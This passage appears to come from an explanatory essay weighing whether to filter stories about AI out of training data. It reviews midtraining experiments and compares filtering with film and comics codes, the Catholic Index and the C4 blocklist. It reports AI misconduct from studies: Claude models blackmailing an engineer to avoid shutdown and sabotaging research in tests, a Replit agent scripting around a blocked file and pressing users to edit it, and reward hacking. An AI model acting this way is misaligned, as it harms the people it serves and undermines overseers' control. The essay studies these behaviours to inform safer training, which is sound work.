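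Two of the team's less successful experiments support the same conclusion. They rewrote 5,219 works of public-domain fiction to include kind and loyal AIs, such as an AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. They also made almost 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the documents about specific dangerous choices, even though the first was 881 million tokens long. Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction devotes too many words to plot and scenery, or that small models can't generalize from kindness in a novel to honesty about a successor. If a model simply absorbed the character of the AIs it read about, the stories should have worked better.

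Later training could also easily overwhelm the improvement. When the team trained all four models on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, all became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining corpus consistently protected them. But the models mostly kept their post-training misalignment rates after more ordinary training on a further 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions.

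Each model was trained only once, which makes the filter's effect less certain than that of the added documents. The fall from 45 to 9 percent with the added documents is very unlikely to be an accident of training, but the filter's fall from 45 to 31 percent could partly be one. The unfiltered model is also an imperfect baseline. Its pretraining came from an earlier project, and it had the strongest tendency of the four models to choose an answer by its position. A model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50 percent, because the team presented the answers in both orders. Some of the unfiltered model's 45 percent may therefore come from this tendency, in which case the filter's real effect was smaller than 14 points.

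The models were small, and their post-training was simple by the standards of leading developers. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. This probably made pretraining look more important than it otherwise would. Tice and colleagues also tested ordinary models for comparison, including OLMo 2, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on none of their synthetic documents. With the same prompt, it chose the misaligned answer on about 8 percent of the article questions, slightly less often than their best unfiltered model. A model evidently doesn't need special text about AI in pretraining to do well on this test. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) also found early evidence from larger models that a little conflicting training can undo the effect of such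 text.

Before post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs (third row of the table) was the worst of the four. After identical post-training, it chose the misaligned answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the filtered model and 34 percent for the unfiltered one. The order was the same on the textbook questions. On this evidence, a developer choosing between removing stories about misaligned AIs and adding more should add more.

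Tice and colleagues offer the possible explanation that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear idea of what it is. Other researchers similarly found that some exposure to toxic language in pretraining led to safer models in the end.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the result reversed when the same kind of documents were added later. Models that got them only in midtraining, or only in the final billion tokens, chose the misaligned answer on 42 and 43 percent of the article questions after post-training, more often than the unfiltered model. In the model that got the documents throughout, the misaligned share also fell sharply early in midtraining, although the proportion of documents about bad AIs stayed the same. The team could not explain the drop, which may be an accident of a single run. Retraining that model and the unfiltered one with different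 random seeds would help to test this.

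## Whether the change survives later training and realistic tests

Tice and colleagues used small models, light post-training and multiple-choice questions with two options. Leading developers follow pretraining with long reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever scored well. Their models then work as agents that read email and run programs, without a list of options to choose from. Two developers have tried adding documents about AI under conditions closer to these. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported in March 2026 that the effect largely disappeared in realistic tests, but in May Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a large effect that lasted.

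### The argument that post-training dominates

In a sceptical 2025 piece, the AI Futures Project had given reasons to expect OpenAI's result. It noted that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and hardly at all like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write online care less about. When models do something their developers didn't want, such as flattering users, the cause is more often a reward in post-training than the training corpus.

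The group expected post-training to matter more over time, as reinforcement learning on hard problems grew from 1–10 percent of the computing used in training to about half by 2026. It thought this training would itself teach a model to pursue success and power. As an early sign, it cited a coding agent at the company Replit that kept trying to edit a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the restriction, then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it. A filter on stories about AI would do nothing about a goal learned this way. But the group admitted it had only an intuition, not a formal argument, that a stage's share of computing reflects its share of influence over a model's values.

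The group's best evidence was the reward-hacking experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which simple post-training removed most of what the model had learned from the documents. If the group turned out to be wrong, it wanted developers to clean their training data rather than ask writers to stop discussing misaligned AI.

One reader replied that the piece was too dismissive of a narrower theory, in which a model falls back on the characters it learned in pretraining once a situation is far enough from anything in post-training. The reader's example was chatbots that encourage people's delusions, much as Iago might. The example is poor, since a model rewarded for pleasing users could do the same without *Othello* in its training data. The theory is still worth testing, because it predicts where stories about AI should matter, which is in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

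### OpenAI's three models

OpenAI started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, or about 340 million tokens. Another trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through the same training on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

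On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on documents about good AIs came first of the three and the one trained on documents about bad AIs came last, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models gave far more aligned answers. The gaps shrank again on the textbook questions, which were a little further from the training documents.

In seven tests of chat behaviour, the models no longer ranked in the expected order. One test used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to draw deceptive replies. The model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did about equally well on five of the seven tests. The first did better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, and the second did better on a set of hard questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well as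 the model trained without these documents on every chat test.

The agent tests included chances to break rules in secret and programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. On average, the three models' scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on good AIs did best on the tests for collusion with another AI and for falsified logs, but worst on a test of verifying long documents.

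OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making AI misbehaviour more salient, so that it mattered less whether the AI in the story behaved well. A model with a clear representation of how AIs go wrong might then learn good behaviour more quickly from later rewards. This would fit Tice and colleagues' odd finding that a model given documents about bad AIs throughout training behaved better after post-training than one given no such documents. It would also weaken the case for filtering, which makes the topic less salient.

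OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers to problems, and it isn't obvious how this would teach a model not to blackmail anyone. Scores on the other chat tests improved during this training, but the blackmail score did not. Another possibility OpenAI raises is that the documents made models better at noticing tests. A model trained on 230,000 accounts of AIs facing temptation might recognise a staged temptation, however those accounts ended. That would also explain why both kinds of document helped, but the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI didn't measure this.

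### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people

In Anthropic's best-known test, a model working as a company's email agent finds out that the company is about to shut it down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96 percent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged this, or had failed to cover such situations, so that the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining. They favour the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools, whereas in the test the model acts on its own.

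In a related test where the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This would make sense if post-training had tied good conduct to a character called Claude, and a different name weakened the connection. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name can explain only part of the problem.

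The team also put a smaller model through a reduced version of Anthropic's post-training that focused on alignment. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If this training had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen. The result is weaker evidence about the rest of post-training, such as programming practice, which the reduced version mostly left out.

The team then tried to change what the model had learned about AIs before post-training. They had a pretrained model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not about blackmail. Just 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the later training stayed the same. A larger collection of stories, articles and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The rate was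 still falling when the team increased the documents to 350 million tokens.

To test whether the improvement would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. All four improved, and the versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it.

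Anthropic claimed when announcing the work on social media that the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post on the LessWrong forum, objects that at least two other explanations fit the same results. The model may have learned blackmail from stories about people and taken the role of an employee about to lose his job, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have masked the problem without addressing its cause. Another commenter defended Anthropic because the experiment does show that text from before post-training can affect blackmail afterwards.

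Both are right because they defend different claims. Kutasov and colleagues have good evidence that the model reverted to something it learned in pretraining, but much weaker evidence that science fiction was the source. This matters for filtering because, if the model was imitating desperate employees, removing HAL 9000 from the training data would not reduce the blackmail. The direct test would be to train a model without the stories about hostile AIs and see whether it still blackmails the engineer, but Kutasov and colleagues only added text.

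Anthropic also reports, in Kutasov and colleagues' shorter account, that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The stories don't fully explain this result, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

Ordinary post-training was also very effective once it included the right material. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three tests, including one for blackmail. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced this to about 1 percent. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, likewise found that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved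 models' behaviour well beyond the subjects covered in training. So the reader was probably right that models fall back on pretraining where post-training has gaps, but the AI Futures Project can reply that developers should fill those gaps.

### Slipping out of character

Other research suggests that post-training constrains a model fairly loosely, even in conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played many characters. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the models' usual assistant, with reviewers and consultants at the near end of the scale and bards and ghosts at the far end. The researchers found nearly the same scale in a version of one model that had only been pretrained. Post-training therefore seems to move a model to one end of a range of characters it already had.

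The models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for help with programming or other well-defined tasks. They drifted away when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one simulated conversation, a drifting model encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping a model's internal activity within the normal range made such responses less common.

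Long sessions may cause models to drift even when they are programming. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some. Some began to drift almost immediately, others took tens of steps, and one hardly changed. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, and a single reminder largely restored their usual tone.

None of this shows models turning into the hostile AIs of fiction. When Lu and colleagues pushed models hard away from the assistant persona, the models often became mystical and theatrical. A filter for stories about AI takeover would not remove stories about characters such as ghosts and bards.

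### Why the two developers got different results

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs in general choosing well or badly in a dilemma | Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs |
| Amount | about 340 million tokens | 14 to 350 million tokens |
| Models | one the size of o4-mini | mostly Anthropic's small and medium models |
| Later training | mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training | general conversations, then in some experiments rewards for harmless behaviour |
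| Main tests | questions, chat behaviour and agent tasks | blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime |

Neither the amount of text nor the stage of training explains the difference, because the larger Anthropic collections were about the same size as OpenAI's and both developers added the documents between pretraining and post-training. The models' sizes may matter, but neither developer published them.

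The two studies' results differ partly because of the tests they used. Anthropic's most striking figures come from a blackmail test, and blackmail was also the only chat test where OpenAI's documents about good AIs worked better than its documents about bad ones. If OpenAI had run no other chat test, the two studies would have seemed to agree. However, Anthropic also found improvements on broader tests.

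The documents could also explain some of the difference. OpenAI's described AIs in general, while many of Anthropic's described Claude and the values it was supposed to hold. Writing effective documents seems to be difficult. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reported that the team working on Gemini 3 Flash spent weeks getting no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities. Their early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The version that worked improved behaviour on most of their safety tests, but not all. OpenAI tried only one collection of documents, written for an earlier experiment, so its result is weak evidence that better documents would fail.

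Later training is the most likely explanation for the rest. Anthropic's rewards for harmless behaviour encouraged the conduct its documents described, whereas OpenAI's rewards were unrelated to that conduct. The fall from 65 to 19 percent also came after only modest general chat training, so it isn't comparable with a result measured after OpenAI's full reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They tested two models on scenarios like the blackmail test. Training on documents about the desired values, then on conversations that demonstrated them, reduced misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough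 examples that included the assistant's reasoning.

### When later training pulls the other way

The best way to find out is to keep the documents the same and change the later training. Baines and colleagues did this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which motive was correct.

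When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model usually followed the one its documents had taught. It chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time after training on the charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after training on the others. The team then changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favour the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens about it. It retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

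Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect, even when the rewards favoured neither motive. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on examples but only 8 points after reinforcement learning. Versions that reasoned before answering often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, but still picked the cheapest crew. This resembles OpenAI's result and suggests that reinforcement learning can weaken the effect of documents even when it rewards nothing bad.

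Assigning crews is much simpler than the decisions that worry safety researchers, and the team ran most versions of the experiment only once. But a small share of conflicting examples is quite realistic. Real programming tasks sometimes give a high score to a model that cheats, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on such tasks.

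Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a similar test in *Shallow Beliefs*. Learning to cheat on programming tasks can cause emergent misalignment, as insecure code did, apparently because models associate cheating with being bad. The researchers tried to break that association beforehand by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed convinced and defended the idea in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. Simply telling the model that cheating was acceptable while it was learning to cheat prevented most of the harm.

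In the same study, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did carry over, and models that learned to cheat took on those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association much more easily than override an old one. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with an invented term with no earlier associations. Their documents used the term for a setting in which AIs may misbehave. After training on harmful advice labelled with the term, the model gave harmful advice 21 percent of the time when the label was absent, compared with 49 percent for a model without the documents. But the method didn't work reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and a plain instruction during training worked better.

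If old associations are this hard to change, decades of writing about bad AIs will be hard to counter with stories about good ones, and removing that writing before pretraining looks more attractive. Kutasov and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since their stories reduced blackmail in models that had already learned from the usual fiction. But they didn't test whether the reduction lasted when those models were later rewarded for behaving badly.

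Even harmless later training can erase the effect of documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage of its documents had disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following. Tice and colleagues' models, by contrast, mostly kept their improvement through further training on programming and multiple-choice questions. The two studies used different documents and tests, so it's hard to say how much ordinary training a given improvement will survive.

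### Whether starting earlier helps

OpenAI suggested that the effect of the documents might last better if a model were trained on them earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. They inserted short comments, written in the voice of a well-behaved assistant, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end.

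The model that had comments throughout its training followed the intended values more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. Adding comments only late in training made almost no difference on either measure, although it was enough to make the model resist users who tried to trick it into harmful answers. In the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model with less training data and 19 points in the larger one.

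This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents worked as well as early ones after post-training. But those documents described choices much like the ones in the test, so late additions may be enough for familiar situations while unfamiliar ones require deeper learning. Minder and colleagues' models were also small, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning, so the early comments were not tested against the kind of training that weakened the documents in OpenAI's and Baines's experiments. The benefit of the comments shrank when post-training didn't match the character in them.

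Minder and colleagues also trained a model without the harmful documents, which made up 5.5 percent of the text. This filter targeted harmful material in general rather than depictions of AI. The filtered model did no better in the dilemmas than one trained on everything, and it was easier to trick than any of the models trained with the comments.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for filtering in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained a very small model on artificial sequences and labelled one of two kinds of answer "misaligned". When pretraining contained more misaligned answers, later training on a few of them spread that behaviour more widely, at least for a hard task. Removing such examples early might therefore limit the damage from bad training later. But the sequences had no meaning and the label was arbitrary, so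 the experiment can't show whether stories about HAL 9000 have the same effect.

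## What is lost along with the targeted material

A filter can improve a model's behavior and still do more harm than good, because it also removes harmless text. This overblocking happens largely because a rule about a topic is much easier to apply than a rule about an author's attitude to it. A censor can quickly see whether a story contains drugs, but has to read it properly to decide whether it makes them attractive, and another censor may disagree. Codes and filters therefore tend to restrict the whole topic, including text that warns against it.

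The rarer the harmful material, the larger the share of harmless documents among those a filter removes. Suppose that one document in a thousand is harmful, and that a filter catches all of these but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, it removes 1,000 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, so 98 percent of what it removes is harmless. This helps explain why the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data.

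### Banned groups and refused stories

The Production Code banned any reference to "sex perversion", which in practice meant homosexuality. According to Cartoon Brew's *How The Hays Code Censored Cartoons And How Animators Responded*, gay characters had appeared in some cartoons before 1934, usually as stereotypes, but Hollywood then ignored homosexuality for decades. The ban also prevented films from criticising hatred of gay people. In the novel that became *Crossfire* (1947), a soldier murders a man for being gay, but the film made the victim Jewish and condemned antisemitism instead.

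The Code also forbade depicting sexual relationships between Black and white people. *Looking a Certain Way*, a California Law Review article about the Code's effect on Black women, reports that studios repeatedly cast white actresses as Black women with white partners, even when Lena Horne or Dorothy Dandridge was available and interested.

The association's reviewers also worried about *Imitation of Life* (1934), in which a light-skinned Black girl named Peola passes for white. The film shows no interracial couple, but the reviewers thought Peola might break the rule "in spirit, if not in fact". Their file describes her race in at least eleven different ways. They eventually approved the film. The film scholar Susan Courtney suspects they did so partly because Peola's mother was a devoted servant, a stereotype the reviewers did nothing to discourage.

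The Code's writers wanted both subjects off the screen, so by their standards the two bans worked. The Comics Code's reviewers, however, sometimes objected to stories that served that code's aims.

The 1954 code forbade ridicule of racial groups. The following year William Gaines of EC submitted "Judgment Day", a reprint of a 1953 story in which an astronaut from Earth inspects a planet of robots. The orange robots give the blue ones worse jobs and housing, although they are identical under the paint, and the astronaut decides that the planet is not ready to join the galactic republic. In the last panel he takes off his helmet, revealing that he is Black. According to Gaines and his editor, Al Feldstein, Charles Murphy told them that the astronaut could not be Black, though the code contained no such rule. Gaines threatened to make the dispute public and printed the story unchanged, in the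 last comic book EC published.

The association refused a Spider-Man story that warned against drugs, which Stan Lee had written after a request from the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. It later amended the code so that comics could show drug addiction as long as they presented it as a vicious habit. The new rule allowed warnings because it depended on how a comic portrayed addiction. Reviewers could apply it because they read every comic, but a developer with billions of documents would have to trust software to make the same judgement.

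### What the Index of forbidden books cost

Individual cases like these don't show how much is lost overall under a code. Economists have tried to measure that loss for a much older system, the indexes of forbidden books that Catholic authorities issued from the 1540s on.

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, first checked whether the indexes worked. For each index, they looked at cities within 500 kilometres of where the authorities issued it and counted how often printers there published each author in the decades before and after. They then compared authors on the index with those not on it, which removes the effect of anything that changed for all authors, such as a slump in printing.

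Before the Paris index of 1544, an author who would appear on it had a 2.3 percent chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. The index lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The Spanish index made almost no difference, probably because the Inquisition had already been prosecuting authors and printers for decades.

The indexes also covered much harmless writing. The Roman index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 works, and more than half contained no passage against religion. The Church banned these because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Some indexes listed classical authors such as Aristotle or Cicero because a Protestant had written the preface to an edition of their work.

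Becker and colleagues also looked for a loss of talent, using 3,670 notable people from a German biographical dictionary and treating each person's place of death as a guide to where they had worked. Among cities with similar total output, those that printed more forbidden books attracted more of these people. In the 129 cities with the fullest records, an extra 100 forbidden books in a decade was associated with about 0.2 more notable newcomers, compared with an average of 0.34 per decade. The relationship is weak, since these cities printed only about 16 forbidden books a decade on average.

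The link may also not be causal. A city that became more tolerant could have attracted both scholars and daring printers, even if the scholars never read a forbidden book. In a magazine article, *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert, 2022), the same economists state more confidently that the Church lost creative people because of censorship. They originally also linked censorship to slower city growth, but left that analysis out of a revised version of *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2023).

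Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, estimated how much scholarship Italy lost. They counted the publications of scholars at Italian universities and academies, including later editions. The median fell from 93 per published scholar in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while the median for Europe as a whole hardly changed. In the sixteenth century, censored authors were far more widely published than the rest, so the Church was removing some of the most influential work.

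One study used a mathematical model to separate the effects of censorship from Italy's other troubles. In the model, each generation of authors draws on the books left by the previous one. Censorship removes some unorthodox books, so the next generation has fewer unorthodox ideas to build on, and printers turn to safer work. Censoring 18 percent of unorthodox books in the model reduced the share of unorthodox authors from 52 to 29 percent over about two centuries. Without censorship, the average scholar's output, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have been 43 percent higher. About half of the loss came from talented people moving into orthodox work. Italy's falling incomes had only about a quarter as large an effect as censorship.

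The reliability of the 43 percent figure depends on the model, because nobody can observe an Italy without the Index, and a count of publications is a crude measure of knowledge. But there is recent evidence that people avoid restricted subjects before anyone forces them to. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines the work of American economists after a "stop list" of words flagged by the US government appeared in early 2025. Economists at universities that relied more on federal money began to use the flagged words less often when writing about gender, race and the environment, compared with other economists in the United States and Britain. The estimates were similar when the researchers excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding, which suggests that self-censorship explains the decline better than cancelled grants do.

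A filter on a training corpus doesn't punish anyone for writing, so it should cause much less of this kind of loss. The gradual loss of ideas in Blasutto and de la Croix's model may be more relevant. Developers now use language models to generate training text for other models, and a model trained on little text about a subject will generate little of value about it. Gaps left by a filter could therefore grow over several generations of models, although this is speculation.

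### A word list and the text it removed

C4 is a well-documented case of overblocking in training data. Developers used this large collection of English web pages, gathered in April 2019, to train several early language models. Its makers discarded any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without this filter to find out what it had removed.

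The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8 percent, but those documents contained 21 percent of the text. They were on average more than three times as long as the ones that remained. This is expected when a rule discards a document for a single listed word, since a long document has more chances to contain one. A novel or a court judgment is much more likely to be removed than a product description.

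Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by subject and found that only 31 percent belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of these and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage.

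The list also removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2 percent of those in English associated with white Americans. This is partly because some listed words are slurs when outsiders use them but ordinary or friendly within a group. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets and may have misclassified many longer documents, but its errors would have to be very large to account for a sevenfold difference.

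Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to work less well for the people whose writing was missing, though they did not test this. They recommended that developers stop using blocklists. Many developers have since turned to classifiers, programs trained to score a whole document. DCLM, the web corpus that Tice and colleagues used, was filtered partly in this way. A classifier can take context into account, but it copies the judgements of whoever chose its training examples, and its mistakes are harder to find than a bad entry on a list. Blocklists are also still in use, including in Tice and colleagues' filter.

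### Toxic text that made models easier to correct

Filtering can have drawbacks even when it removes exactly what the developer intended. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean text from C4, and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in shares ranging from zero to 25 percent. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the toxicity of their writing from 0 to 100.

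| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Training on example answers | 39 | 38 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. After every kind of correction it was less toxic than the clean model, although the difference was small for two of the corrections. With strong steering, it was also harder to trick into harmful answers, with deliberate attacks succeeding 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the clean model.

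Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length one, its entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j.

The dot product measures how closely two directions line up, so 0 means a concept has its own direction and 1 means it shares one. Pushing a model away from an entangled concept also disturbs whatever overlaps with it. In a small model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and it became less so as the researchers added examples. On this account, a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, which makes it difficult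 to remove without disturbing them.

The evidence for this explanation in the larger models is modest. Simple detectors that read the models' internal activity were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate at recognising toxic text in a model trained with 4chan than in one trained without it. The benefit of adding 4chan was also limited, because with most corrections toxicity began to rise again once 4chan made up more than 10 or 15 percent of the training text. Strong steering made the models' writing less fluent, especially that of the model trained on 4chan.

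The findings on toxicity may also not apply to depictions of AI. A model can recognise an insult from a single sentence, whereas a scheming AI in a story may sound polite. Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AIs seemed to help only when they were present throughout training. The toxicity result is a good reason to test a model after post-training before deciding that a filter helped, but not a reason for developers to seek out stories about dangerous AIs.

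### What a model would not know about AI

Tice and colleagues tested a filter that removes discussion of AI from pretraining data, but when they released an early version of their results, one of the team wrote that they did not expect to recommend it. The main concern was that models would become much worse at reasoning about AI, and so less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers and the public about AI's risks.

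A model trained on the data that remained after the blocklist was applied would be poor at helping a civil servant draft rules for AI or a researcher look for flaws in a safety test. The team's benchmarks did not measure this loss.

A developer could give a filtered model the missing documents when a user needs them, but a few documents in a prompt are a poor substitute for having learned a field. The developer could also keep an unfiltered model for researchers, but that would leave safety research to the model it trusted less.

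A narrower filter would lose much less. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be worthwhile for some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before answering. A model that had read these could work out when someone was watching. They cite earlier research in which careful filtering left models ignorant of a chosen technical subject. Filtering out only such discussions is close to Westover's proposal and would leave a model able to discuss AI policy, but it would still make the model less helpful to people who design monitoring systems.

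Ignorance could also affect how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues point out that their filtered model had seen almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations, and so probably knew little about why deceiving its developers would be harmful. During reinforcement learning, a model that finds a way to cheat on a programming test and is rewarded for it may recognise this as reward hacking if it has read about the subject. Otherwise, it might treat cheating as what the task requires and learn to do it more often.

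However, a filter that removes text about AI still leaves a vast amount of writing about people who cheat and lie, and about why others object. That may be enough for a model to learn to recognise most misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues' filtered model chose misaligned answers less often than the unfiltered one, both before and after post-training. Developers can also teach a model about reward hacking during post-training. But if a model has learned that cheating is wrong, later learning to cheat may make it more broadly misaligned.

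Some researchers see this broad misalignment as a useful warning. When training goes slightly wrong today, the model may start talking like a villain, which is hard to miss. These researchers worry that a model with no villainous AIs to imitate would go wrong in a narrower way, perhaps by cheating only when it was unlikely to be caught, and that its developers would notice much later.

The evidence so far suggests that filtering does not weaken the alarm. Tice and colleagues' filtered model became broadly misaligned like the others after training on harmful advice. But it could still learn villainy from human characters, and a small model trained on bad medical advice may not be a good guide to what a leading model would do. Even if filtering did weaken the alarm, developers would have to weigh that against having fewer villainous models.

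Filtering could also make one warning sign easier to interpret. If an ordinary model tries to gain power, it may be imitating AIs described in its training data, or it may have learned in training that power helps it succeed. If a model trained without descriptions of power-seeking AIs did the same, the second explanation would be more likely. A developer could train a filtered model just for this test and never release it.

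The last cost is closest to Fortnow's complaint about bland comics. Many stories about dangerous AIs are also about how people treat them. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, HAL breaks down because its designers built it to tell the truth and its controllers then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. A blocklist that includes HAL's name removes a good account of what can happen when people give a machine conflicting orders.

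This sort of complexity may be useful in training. In the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues, the AI often rejects a temptation. But these documents also differed in length and subject from the team's less effective stories, and the team did not test them without the temptation, so the temptation may not be why they worked.

A filter for material about AI would mainly remove dilemmas that human characters seldom face, such as whether to let someone retrain you or what you owe to a copy of yourself. Moral complexity in general would remain, because the model would still train on *Macbeth* and on any novel about loyalty or ambition that had no machines in it.

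## How restricted content and unwanted traits get through

A filter can remove a great deal of harmless text and still miss part of its target. The film and comics codes had the same problem, as writers hinted at what they could not show and some people sought out what the codes kept from them. A model in training can't seek out what was removed, but it can acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to it.

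### Hints and new names

Hollywood's own censors helped the studios hint at restricted content. One of them, Jason Joy, wanted films to suggest it in ways that experienced adults would understand but that meant nothing to children. If anyone complained, the studio could reply that the complainer had imagined it.

The best-known example is in *Casablanca* (1942). Ilsa goes to Rick's rooms at night and they embrace. The film dissolves to the airport tower for about three and a half seconds, then returns to Rick, who is smoking at the window and asks her to go on with her story. Breen had told Warner Bros. that the script suggested a sexual affair, and recommended replacing the fade-out with a dissolve and keeping beds and couches off the set. In an essay about those seconds, Maltby argues that the film supports both the view that they slept together and the view that they didn't.

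Gay characters got through in the same way. In *The Maltese Falcon* (1941), the crook Joel Cairo has a gardenia-scented calling card. Sam Spade calls another crook's young bodyguard a "gunsel", which sounds like a word for a gunman but was slang for an older man's young male lover.

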